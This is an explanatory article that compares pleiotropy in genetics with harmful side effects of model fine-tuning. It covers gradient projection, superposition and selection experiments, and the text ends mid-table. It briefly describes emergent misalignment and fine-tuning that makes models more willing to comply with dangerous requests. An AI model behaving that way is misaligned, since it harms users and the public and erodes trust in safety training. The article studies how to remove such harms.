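# Whether training can remove a harmful side effect bundled with a useful learned capability

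## What does it mean for a harmful side effect to be bundled with a useful capability?

A harmful side effect is bundled with a useful capability when a machine-learning model acquires the two together and they tend to change together. The model was trained for the capability but not for the side effect. A much-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow harmful task behaves badly in many other situations. The problem is more general, since developers who teach a model one thing often find that they have changed others. Whether further training, or different training from the start, can remove the harm and keep the capability depends on why the two came together. Biologists have studied a similar problem in genetics, called pleiotropy, for more than a century.

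### How training changes a model

The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The network multiplies by numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. A variant is one setting of all these numbers. Two variants of the same network run the same code, but one may translate French well while the other produces gibberish.

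Developers train a network using a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs in the training data. For a language model, the loss usually reflects how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss measures only what its designers included in it.

Gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering the loss. For every parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, η is the step size, and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per parameter. Training repeats this many times. Because each step uses only the slopes at the current parameters, the final parameters depend on the starting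 parameters as well as on the data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to teach an assistant a speciality. The basic procedure does not confine the change to the speciality. Each training step adjusts any parameter whose change lowers the loss on the new data, including parameters that the model's other behaviours depend on.

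### Pleiotropy and its two kinds

Pleiotropy is the effect of one gene or mutation on several traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of cystic fibrosis, where mutations that damage the lungs also make men infertile. Pleiotropy is antagonistic when a mutation helps one trait and harms another, for example by making an animal mature sooner but have fewer young. In a pooled analysis of 558 human traits that Zhang reviews, the median gene with any detectable effect influenced five. This suggests that pleiotropy is more limited than theorists long assumed, since they thought every mutation affected every trait to some degree. Such counts depend on which traits researchers measure and how finely. Similarly, people find a model's side effects only where they test for them.

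Geneticists distinguish two ways one cause can affect two traits. In horizontal pleiotropy, it affects each trait separately. In vertical pleiotropy, it affects one trait, which then affects the other.

Mutations in the gene for αB-crystallin are Zhang's example of the horizontal kind. The protein is a chaperone, which keeps other proteins folded and stops them from clumping. It is a major structural protein of the eye's lens and is also abundant in heart muscle. The R120G mutation, which swaps a single amino acid, gave members of one French family cataracts, heart disease and muscle disease, as Cortese, Currò and colleagues (2023) recount in *Mutations in alpha‐B‐crystallin cause autosomal dominant axonal Charcot–Marie–Tooth disease…*. The faulty protein damages each organ separately, so the heart disease is not a result of the cataracts.

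With other mutations in the same gene, these harms can occur separately. *Crystallin gene mutations in Indian families with inherited pediatric cataract* reports one that causes only cataract, and notes that nobody knows why some mutations affect only the eye. Another, R157H, was found in a patient with heart disease. Thorkelsson and Chin (2024), in *Role of the Alpha-B-Crystallin Protein in Cardiomyopathic Disease*, explain that the altered protein binds poorly to a heart-specific stretch of titin, a large muscle protein, but binds normally to a stretch found in muscle more generally. This could explain why the mutation affects the heart but not the skeletal muscles.

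The sickle-cell mutation is the standard vertical case, in which each effect causes the next. It changes one letter in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, which replaces the amino acid glutamic acid with valine. *Sickle cell disease* (Taher, Aminondin and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects in people who inherit two copies. The valine makes a sticky patch on the protein. When the haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, its molecules join into stiff fibres that bend the cell into a sickle shape. The rigid cells lodge in small blood vessels and reduce the oxygen supply to the tissue beyond them, which causes attacks of severe pain.

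### The test that tells them apart

Researchers can tell which kind of pleiotropy is present by holding the first trait fixed and checking whether the second still changes. Zhang imagines a mutation that raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. Researchers could compare the life spans of carriers and non-carriers with similar blood pressure. If the difference in life span disappears, the mutation shortened life entirely through blood pressure, and the pleiotropy is vertical. If the difference is unchanged, the pleiotropy is horizontal. If it shrinks but doesn't disappear, both kinds are present.

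In a simple linear model of the test, let g be 0 without the mutation and 1 with it, and let the two traits be A = a + αg and B = b + βA + γg. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of the mutation on B of αβ + γ, where αβ is the effect through A and γ is the rest. Fixing A removes αβ, so the test measures γ. In vertical pleiotropy γ is zero, and in horizontal pleiotropy αβ is zero.

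Medicine has rough examples of both results. Cortese and colleagues describe a carrier of the R120G mutation who had cataract surgery when he was three months old. In his early thirties, tests still found damage to his sensory and motor nerves, which the mutation can also cause. This is a single case and not an experiment, but the outcome is what we would expect if the two harms arise separately.

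In sickle-cell disease, blocking an early step does stop the later ones. The gene-editing treatment exa-cel disrupts a control region of a gene that normally represses fetal haemoglobin, a form that the sickle mutation does not affect. The patient's new red cells then carry large amounts of fetal haemoglobin, though the sickle mutation remains in place, according to *CRISPR Technology*. Of the 30 patients followed for long enough to judge, 29 went at least twelve months without a crisis caused by blocked blood vessels, according to AABB's *Gene Therapy Prevents Vaso-Occlusive Crises in Patients With SCD* (2024).

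The test is hard to apply because people with the same blood pressure may differ in other ways that affect how long they live. An intervention is therefore better evidence than a comparison, and Zhang lists reliably separating the two kinds of pleiotropy as one of the field's open problems. *HOPS*, a study of human genetic variants, points to another sign of vertical pleiotropy, which is that the link between the traits should hold whichever variant triggers it. For example, any variant that raises LDL cholesterol should also raise the risk of coronary disease, because the cholesterol itself causes the harm.

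### The same patterns in a trained model

The counterpart of horizontal pleiotropy in a model is a set of shared parameters, weights that contribute to more than one behaviour. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer medical questions briefly, and some of the weights they change also help it decline dangerous requests. The model then gives shorter answers and is more likely to comply with dangerous requests, even though the first change does not cause the second.

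The counterpart of vertical pleiotropy is a harm that results from the capability itself. A model that learns to find security flaws in software so that its owner can repair them can use the same skill to find flaws in other people's software. *HOPS* describes a sign that also applies here. If the harm follows from the skill, it should appear no matter what data or method taught the skill.

Some harmful side effects only seem to be bundled with a useful capability. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* describes spurious pleiotropy, in which a genetic marker seems to affect two traits only because it sits near two separate mutations. Similarly, a model trained on data that pairs good code with insulting comments could learn both habits simply because both were in the data, and cleaner data might be enough to fix the problem.

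To run the test on a model, an experimenter would block the capability and check whether the side effect remains. Training the capability away would also change any parameters it shares with the side effect, so the side effect might vanish even in a purely horizontal case. Withholding a tool or a piece of information that the capability requires gives a clearer result because it leaves the weights unchanged.

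Developers also differ from doctors in wanting to keep the first trait in the chain, the useful capability. In sickle-cell disease, the first trait is haemoglobin that forms fibres, which is itself unwanted, so a treatment can block it. In the linear model above, a developer can reduce γ in a horizontal bundle without changing A. In a vertical bundle, γ is already zero, so the developer must either weaken β, the link from capability to harm, or accept less of the capability.

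### Four reasons why a bundle may persist

A bundle is separable if some variant of the system keeps the capability without the side effect. That variant is reachable if a particular optimiser can arrive at it from a given starting point, data and objective. An optimiser is any procedure that changes a system to improve its score, including natural selection and gradient descent. Both definitions need thresholds for how much capability must survive and how much harm is tolerable, and a bundle may be separable only when those thresholds are lax.

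A bundle may persist because no harmless variant exists. In a toy network with one parameter w, where capability and harm both equal w, no setting gives much of one and little of the other. If a second parameter v is added so that harm becomes w − v while capability stays w, setting v equal to w keeps all of the capability and removes all of the harm. Inseparability can therefore be a property of a particular network rather than of the task, although extra parameters will not help where exercising the capability is itself the harm.

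A harmless variant may also exist that the optimiser cannot reach. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss, and reaching the harmless variant may require passing through parameter settings where the loss is higher, or taking more steps than the developers can afford.

Or the optimiser could reach the harmless variant, but training favours the harmful one, perhaps because it scores better on the objective or is easier to reach from the starting point.

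Finally, training may not penalise the harm. The harmful and harmless variants then have the same loss, and whichever arises first can persist. Huntington's disease is a close biological parallel. Its symptoms typically appear after the age of reproduction, when natural selection has little effect. Zhang notes that the mutations responsible also increase fertility, so selection may actively favour them. A single bundle can therefore have more than one of these causes.

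The causes can be difficult to tell apart even in a well-studied case. The sickle mutation persists because people with one copy of it resist malaria. Haemoglobin C, which results from a different change at the same position in the protein, also protects against malaria, and two copies of it cause only a mild blood disorder. Yet the sickle form is common across much of Africa, the Middle East and India, while haemoglobin C is common only in parts of West Africa.

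Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, modelled the competition between the two mutations. When both start at equal frequencies, the sickle form always eliminates haemoglobin C. While a mutation is rare, nearly everyone who has it has a single copy, and a single sickle copy protects better than a single copy of haemoglobin C. Few people yet have the two sickle copies that cause severe disease. Haemoglobin C can persist only if it is already common enough when the sickle form arrives. In one simulation, it persisted when it started at 5.6 per cent and the sickle form at 0.3 per cent. In this model, selection can therefore favour the harsher variant even when a milder one is available.

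Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, used fitness estimates from a sample in Burkina Faso and reached a different forecast. In that sample, people with two copies of haemoglobin C had the highest fitness. In his model, haemoglobin C starts at 1 per cent in a population where the sickle form is already established, replaces all other forms in about 5,000 years, and raises average fitness by about 11 per cent. If Hedrick's estimates are right, the bundle persists because selection has not yet had time to remove it. A better variant exists in both models, but their forecasts of whether selection will reach it differ because they use different fitness values.

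If an optimiser can reach no variant that has the capability without the harm, it will fail to separate them. This is true by definition, so it gives no reason to think that any actual bundle is permanent. Which variants are reachable depends on the network, the starting variant, the data, the objective, the training procedure and the number of steps. Developers can change all of these, which may bring other variants within reach. A failed attempt therefore rules out only the set-up that failed, and any of the four reasons could explain it. A single success shows that a harmless variant with the capability exists and that the optimiser can reach it, as far as the tests for capability and harm can detect.

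## When can gradient descent change one behaviour and leave another alone?

For one small step, gradient descent can change one behaviour and leave another alone unless the two respond to the parameters in exactly proportional ways. Exact proportionality is easy to avoid in a network with billions of parameters. It is harder to take thousands of such steps while protecting many capabilities and end with a network that no longer has the harmful side effect.

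### What one step does to an untrained behaviour

Let h be a number that measures the harm and varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the average probability that a model complies with a dangerous request. A training step moves the parameters by −η∇L. To estimate the effect on h, multiply the distance each parameter moved by how steeply h depends on it, then add up the results. That sum is a dot product:

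change in h ≈ −η ∇L·∇h

If the dot product of the loss gradient ∇L and the harm gradient ∇h is positive, a training step also lowers the harm. If it is negative, the step raises the harm, even though the loss doesn't include it. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the harm stays the same to first order, meaning that any remaining change shrinks with the square of the step size η. For example, with ∇L = (2, 1), ∇h = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1, the dot product is −1 and the harm rises by about 0.1.

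Shared parameters do not always cause interference. Suppose one behaviour has the gradient (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Both depend on both parameters, but a gradient step on the first leaves the second alone, because the changes to the two parameters have opposite effects on the second and cancel out.

Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (directly opposed) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (the same direction). If training should lower both losses, a negative cosine means they conflict. The cosine ignores the size of the gradients, so a slight conflict between two large gradients can do more damage than a direct conflict between two small ones.

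The rule also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each parameter. If two behaviours have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), those gradients are orthogonal, but if the optimiser halves the step in the second parameter, a step for one behaviour changes the other.

### Projecting a step so that the capability stays fixed

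Suppose a developer wants to reduce h without changing a capability measure c, whose gradient is g. The direction −∇h reduces the harm fastest but may also change c. The remedy is to subtract the part of the step that lies along g:

d = −∇h + (∇h·g / g·g) g

The dot product of d and g is zero, so c stays fixed to first order, while harm falls at a rate equal to the squared length of d. The projected step achieves a fraction 1 − cos² of the unrestricted step's harm reduction, where cos is the cosine of the angle between ∇h and g. This fraction is 64 per cent at a cosine of 0.6 and 19 per cent at 0.9. A large overlap between the two gradients therefore slows the removal of the harm but does not prevent it.

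To protect several capabilities, the developer removes the part of the step that lies in the span of their gradients, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The method fails when ∇h lies in that span, because the projected step is then zero. This can happen even when no single capability has a gradient parallel to ∇h. For example, in a network with two parameters, the protected gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole plane, so no direction is left for the step.

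A zero step can also occur when the two goals don't conflict. If the harm falls whenever the capability rises, the two gradients are parallel, but ordinary training would improve both. PCGrad (2020), an older method, avoids stopping in this case by projecting only when gradients conflict. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places PCGrad in a line of work on training one network for several tasks, along with CAGrad (2021), which looks for a step that improves the average across tasks while limiting how much the worst-off task loses.

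Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied projection to the safety training of language models. They prove that the projected direction reduces the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves the chosen capability losses fixed to first order. They estimated the capability gradients from small samples of general data and recomputed them every few steps.

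In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers raised the score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5. It also cut accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3 to 0.8 per cent, and lowered a score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. With projection, StrongReject reached 87.4, SimpleQA 3.6 and instruction-following 63.0. Projection slightly reduced the safety gain but prevented most of the losses on the other two tests. The method protects only what its reference gradients represent, and it did almost nothing for a test of robustness to altered text, where the score fell from 77.6 to 69.5 without projection and to 69.7 with it.

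### Why the protection wears off

Gradients change as the parameters move, so a direction that leaves a capability unchanged at first may not continue to do so. Suppose the capability is w₁ + w₂² and the model is at (0.75, 0.5), where the capability equals 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). A move of (−0.5, 0.5) is orthogonal to that gradient but raises the capability to 1.25. A move one-tenth as long raises it only to 1.0025. Shorter steps, each projected to be orthogonal to the current gradient, keep the capability much closer to 1.

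Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse the reverse situation, in which developers fine-tune a safe model for a harmless purpose and want it to stay safe. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a small set of sensitive directions and that fine-tuning starts out almost orthogonal to them. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still turn the path towards those directions, and the distance moved along them then grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Because the damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so it starts slowly and can look sudden later.

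Springer and colleagues call this outcome inevitable, but their proof holds only if the curvature points into the sensitive directions. They did not measure that curvature directly because doing so takes too much compute for large models. Their analysis still gives good reason to distrust a projection that developers compute once and never update.

Sun and colleagues tested this in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The model scored 3.35 per cent on SimpleQA when they recomputed the reference gradients every five steps and 1.50 per cent when they never recomputed them, about the same as with no projection. On one test of general knowledge, however, the fixed projection scored higher, with 74.9 against 72.8 for the updated one.

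Projection also gives no protection when a model is already at the minimum of its capability loss, because the gradient of that loss is zero and there is nothing to project away. To first order, a step in any direction doesn't change the loss, but a large step may still destroy the capability. Developers can instead protect the model's outputs, whose gradients need not be zero at that point, or use the curvature of the loss.

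### Pareto-stationary points

A variant is Pareto-stationary when, to first order, no small step improves all the measures at once. This happens exactly when some set of non-negative weights, not all zero, makes the weighted sum of the loss gradients zero. With one capability and one harm, the two loss gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, or one of them must be zero.

Training on a weighted sum of losses settles only at Pareto-stationary points, because it stops when the gradient of the total is zero, which is the condition in the test. So if developers train against a harm until progress stops and then find that the gradients for improving the capability and reducing the harm point in opposite directions, they learn little, because they would find this whether or not a harmless variant existed elsewhere.

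### One example in four cases

A made-up network with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, shows how differently gradient descent can end. The harm is w₁ and the capability is f, with a target value of 1. The loss is (f − 1)² + w₁², so training penalises both missing capability and harm. Training starts at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), where the capability is at its target and the harm is 1. The cases differ only in the formula for f.

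| Case | Capability f | Where plain gradient descent ends | Final loss | Harmless variants with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | w₁ | w₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| B | w₁ + w₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | w₁ + w₂² | (0.5, 0), a saddle | 0.5 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
| D | w₁ − w₂² + 2w₂³ | (0.5, 0), a local minimum | 0.5 | (0, 1) |

In case A, capability and harm are the same number, w₁, and training leaves half of each. Making the harm penalty nine times heavier would reduce w₁ to 0.1, leaving a tenth of each.

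Case B has a second parameter that adds capability without harm. The gradient of f is (1, 1) and the gradient of the harm is (1, 0), so the projected harm-reducing step is (−0.5, 0.5). Two such steps lead from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and f stays at 1 throughout. Plain gradient descent also reaches (0, 1), but it loses some capability and then regains it.

Case C also has harmless variants, but w₂ starts at zero, where the slope of w₂² is zero, so gradient descent never moves it. Projection also fails, because f and the harm both have the gradient (1, 0). Training moves to (0.5, 0) and stops. This point is a saddle, where the loss curves up in one direction and down in another. If a small disturbance changes w₂ to ε, the loss becomes 0.5 − ε² + ε⁴, which is below 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the disturbance grows by about a fifth at each step, so it becomes a hundred times larger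 in about 25 steps. The network then moves to (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the sign of ε.

In case D, a small disturbance does not help. Near w₂ = 0 the term −w₂² dominates, so moving w₂ either way reduces the capability and raises the loss. The point (0.5, 0) is a local minimum with a loss of 0.5, although the loss at (0, 1) is zero. The lowest path between them crosses a ridge at w₂ = 1/3, where the loss is about 0.538. A network that gets past the ridge will descend to the harmless variant.

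At the stopping points of cases A, C and D, the capability loss has the gradient (−1, 0) and the harm penalty has the gradient (1, 0), so their cosine is −1 in all three cases. Yet case A has no harmless variant, case C has two that are easy to reach, and case D has one behind a ridge. Measuring the curvature would identify the saddle in case C, but it would make case D look more hopeless than case A. Finding case D's harmless variant at (0, 1) would require searching further from the stopping point.

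### More features than dimensions

Real networks have far more parameters than these examples, but they also have far more behaviours to store. Interpretability researchers describe a network's internal state as a list of numbers, called the activation vector. Each concept or property of the input, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than m features there, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

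*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which five features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, a readout along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second adds 0.31 of interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such interference does limited damage when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

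When two features overlap, their gradients can overlap too. Suppose a later part of the network's response to the activation vector x is u·x, where u is a vector of trainable weights. When only feature i is active at strength 1, x is that feature's direction, and so is the gradient of the response with respect to u. Training the response to one feature therefore changes the response to another in proportion to the overlap between their directions.

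If the directions overlap but none is a weighted sum of the others, projection can still change one response without changing the rest. When there are more features than dimensions, at least one direction must be a weighted sum of the others. The pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so holding the responses to any two features constant fixes both numbers in u, and therefore the other three responses. If one of those three is harmful, its gradient lies in the span of the protected gradients, so projection removes the whole gradient and training can't change the harmful response.

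The minimum overlap can be very small in a wide network. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known bound on this overlap. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, this is about 0.015. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m, so doubling the width roughly halves the squared overlap. They found that four families of open language models do store many overlapping features, and that the overlaps shrink with width about as expected.

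Superposition therefore limits how many behaviours a network can keep separate, but a particular harm and a particular capability may still be orthogonal. The limit also depends on how the network reads its features. Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features stored in a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare enough.

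### Measured conflict and the size of the network

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by training small networks on pairs of tasks with four binary inputs. The easy tasks were to copy an input, and the hard ones were to report whether two inputs differed. Both tasks in a pair shared a hidden layer of 1 to 20 units, and the team trained each version 100 times. With three units, the mean cosine between the two tasks' gradients was about −0.81, and accuracy on the pair of hard tasks averaged 88 and 86 per cent. With seven or more units, every run learned both tasks perfectly.

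Gradient conflict generally weakened as the layer grew, but the mean cosine between the two tasks' gradients stayed negative even in networks that learned everything. In these networks, the two tasks were compatible even though their gradients opposed each other on average during training.

The same team fine-tuned larger models with adapters of different sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, larger adapters generally reduced the share of steps on which two tasks conflicted. In BERT, an older and smaller language model, results varied between task pairs, and for one pair the share tended to rise. Wu and colleagues point out that this measure depends only on the sign of the cosine between the two tasks' gradients. As the typical cosine falls from a positive value towards zero, more steps may have a slightly negative cosine even though the gradients typically overlap less.

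In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text with a rare, made-up task inserted. For the neurons most involved in that task, they compared the task's gradient with the gradient from the rest of the text. The mean cosine between the two was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely from batch to batch, and almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, training on ordinary text kept overwriting what the network had just learned about the rare task.

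Their explanation is that training on a behaviour mostly stops changing the parameters once the network has learned it well, because little error remains to correct. A large network can learn common tasks this thoroughly and still have capacity for rare ones. This should also make it easier to remove a harmful behaviour without disturbing a well-learned capability. But by the same reasoning, a large model could keep a rare harmful behaviour that ordinary training would erase from a small one.

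Two other papers find a weaker benefit from size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured interference between different wordings of the same prompts and found it about as severe in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) uses a simplified statistical model in which the chance that a training step conflicts with no task rises only gradually with the number of parameters and falls as tasks are added. Extra capacity helps in most of these measurements, but none shows a size at which conflict disappears.

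The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients can be a poor measure of how related the tasks are. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied networks that predict properties of molecules. When the tasks used the same molecules, gradient similarity closely tracked how related the tasks were. When each task had its own molecules, the link weakened, because the gradients also reflected differences between the molecules. Tests for harm and tests for capability nearly always use different prompts, so comparing their gradients probably has the same problem.

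*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical networks on one task and then on another. Forgetting was greatest when the two tasks' gradients were directly opposed. When the tasks partly conflicted, the cosine between the gradients varied widely, in part because a gradient can become very small near a compromise between the tasks. The paper concludes that gradient overlap describes conflict at one point and is not a full theory of forgetting.

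### What brings a harmless variant within reach

Of the usual remedies, only adding parameters helps in case A. A new parameter that raises the capability but not the harm turns the problem into case B. In case D, such a parameter opens a route around the ridge, but making the model larger does not guarantee that it will have one.

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) divided the added weights into groups and regrouped them during training, which kept the gradients of different groups nearly perpendicular. However, Chindemi and Grewe argue in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) that ordinary training does not by itself give each function its own identifiable set of weights. Even a separate module may end up serving several functions, so changing it to alter one can still disturb another.

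Noise helps when the obstacle is small. Developers usually compute each gradient from a random batch of data, which adds noise to every step. In case C almost any noise in w₂ is enough, but in case D the noise must be large enough to carry the network over the ridge. A restart can avoid the ridge. If training in case D begins at (1, 0.5), where the capability is also 1, gradient descent leads to (0, 1). For a language model, a restart may mean going back to an earlier saved version or repeating the original training, which takes far more compute.

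Different data can also remove a barrier. Suppose the developer in case D adds examples of another task, with loss 0.2(w₂ − 1)². These examples push w₂ upwards from the start, so the false minimum disappears and (0, 1) is the only remaining resting point. In the simplified networks that Huang and colleagues analyse, the features with the highest product of frequency and importance survive. They suggest that adding examples of a rare task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

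Even when gradient descent could remove the harm, whether it does depends on the objective. If the developer in case B drops the harm penalty, the loss is already zero at the starting point, so training doesn't change the model and the harm remains.

In language models, changing the training method can greatly change how much training on one task disturbs another. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised training on science cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31 to 10 per cent, while reinforcement learning on science left it at 31. Both methods raised science accuracy,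 but reinforcement learning raised it more.

The cosines between weight changes for different tasks were about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning and 0.1 or more under supervised training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower cosines partly to their method scoring each answer against the average for the same question, which cancels the part of the gradient that all the answers share. But the weight changes were also about 250 times smaller under reinforcement learning, and smaller changes disturb other behaviours less whatever their direction. Also, the first-order rule compares a weight change with the gradient of the other behaviour, while these cosines compare two weight changes. The accuracy scores are therefore better evidence than the cosines that the choice of training method can protect other capabilities.

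## Can selection separate traits that share genes?

Selection has separated many traits that share genes, in nature and in breeding experiments. But some pairs have resisted strong selection, and in one experiment on flies, most of the change began to disappear as soon as selection stopped.

Selection makes an allele, or version of a gene, more common in a population if its carriers leave more offspring than average. An allele that affects several traits spreads or disappears according to its total effect on fitness, which is an individual's expected reproductive success. A harmful effect can therefore spread if the same allele has a benefit that outweighs it.

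### Why selection leaves late harm in place

Ageing is the classic example. Other things being equal, an animal that stayed vigorous would leave more offspring than one that declined, so selection should oppose ageing. In *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, Williams (1957) argued that ageing persists because some of the genes that cause it are useful earlier in life.

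His theory requires a species to have a body that is not itself passed on to offspring. It also requires alternative alleles, some of which help at one age and harm at another. Finally, the chance of reproducing must fall with age. This would happen even in a species that did not age, because some animals die every year, so fewer are alive at ten than at five.

Williams wrote the overall selective value of a gene as a product with one factor for each of its effects:

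W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂)…

Here m is the size of an effect, positive or negative, and p is the share of an individual's expected reproduction that the effect influences. Suppose an allele gives a 2 per cent benefit from birth, so that p is 1. It also causes a 20 per cent harm, but only from an age when 5 per cent of expected reproduction remains, so that p is 0.05. Then W = 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, and the allele spreads even though the harm is ten times as large as the benefit. If the same harm began before maturity, W would be 1.02 × 0.80, or about 0.82, and selection would remove the allele.

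Selection still acts against the late harm. Williams imagined a mutation that helps bones to calcify in youth but later calcifies the arteries. Once the mutation is common, selection favours any other gene that protects the arteries without weakening the bones. Reducing the damage further brings less advantage as the damage shrinks, and Williams thought that selection would probably never remove it completely. He described ageing as a set of side effects that have "only been partly expurgated by further selection".

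Genetic drift, the random fluctuation of allele frequencies, limits how far this clean-up can go. Selection can act on a difference in fitness only if the difference is large enough to outweigh drift. Zhang puts this threshold at about one divided by the effective population size, a measure of how many individuals contribute to the next generation. For vertebrates, that is about 1 in 100,000. The late harm in the example above reduces fitness by 1 per cent, so by this rough calculation selection could in principle shrink it to a thousandth of its original size. Ageing persists, which suggests that protective mutations are rare or reduce fitness in other ways, that new alleles with harmful late effects keep spreading, or that most of the harm comes at ages few wild animals reach.

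Williams also expected the evolution of ageing to reinforce itself. Each gene that causes decline lowers the chance of reproducing late in life, so the next such gene spreads more easily. He predicted that many organs would deteriorate together, because selection acts most strongly against whichever one fails first. If he was right, ageing consists of many separate bundles of benefit and harm, and no single change could remove it.

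The theory predicts slower ageing in species whose adults face less danger. Birds can escape predators by flying, and they tend to live longer than mammals of similar size. The ostrich and the emu, the only flightless birds among 45 species with reliable records, were both among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans, even though large animals usually live longer. Two species are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the rate of ageing can evolve when the balance of selection changes.

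Williams admitted that convincing examples of the genes he needed were hard to find, but researchers have since found many. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* reviews yeast strains that live longer because they lack a single gene. In direct competition, 65 per cent of them had lower fitness than normal yeast, mostly because they grew more slowly. The other 35 per cent showed no such loss, although some may have disadvantages that appear only outside the laboratory. The result gives no reason to think that every gain in life span must reduce fitness.

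### Predicting the response of two traits

Williams's formula follows one gene, but most traits depend on many. To predict how the average values of several traits will change in one generation, biologists use the breeder's equation:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average. β is the selection gradient, which measures how steeply fitness rises or falls with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are each trait's genetic variance, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how far the same inheritance raises or lowers two traits together.

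Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Selection favours an increase in the first and, half as strongly, a decrease in the second:

G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and β = (1, −0.5)

Change in the first trait = 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6

Change in the second trait = 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3

The second trait rises by 0.3 even though selection opposes it. Without that opposition, it would have risen by 0.8. If the second trait is a harm that comes late in life, as in Williams's theory, selection against it may be much weaker. With β = (1, −0.05), the trait rises by 0.75.

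Stronger selection can separate the two traits. A gradient of −0.8 on the second trait keeps it constant, while the first still rises by 0.36. With a gradient of −1, the first rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.2. The correlation therefore slows separation but doesn't prevent it. Separation is impossible in this model only if the correlation is perfect (a covariance of 1), because the two traits then always change by the same amount.

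The equation describes a population's current variation. Selection uses up some of that variation and mutation adds more, so G can change over many generations. G also does not show why two traits are correlated, because two pairs of traits can have similar correlations even though they develop in different ways.

### The butterfly experiment

In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (2008), Allen, Beldade and colleagues compared two such pairs in the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre inside a black disc and a gold ring. The team studied the eyespots' size and their colour composition, meaning the proportions of black and gold. Butterflies with one large eyespot tended to have other large ones, and those with one black eyespot tended to have other black ones. The genetic correlation between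 two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour composition.

The team selected each trait for ten generations. In some lines they selected two eyespots in the same direction, for example to make both larger, and in others they made one larger and the other smaller. Each direction had two replicate lines. In a typical generation they measured about 200 females per line and mated the 35 to 40 most extreme with randomly chosen males. Unselected lines served as controls.

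The table gives the range of response rates across the lines. Each rate is the change in one eyespot per unit of selection. Selection here means the accumulated difference between the chosen females and the population they came from.

| Trait | Genetic correlation | Response to selection in the same direction | Response to selection in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyespot size | 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
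| Colour composition | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

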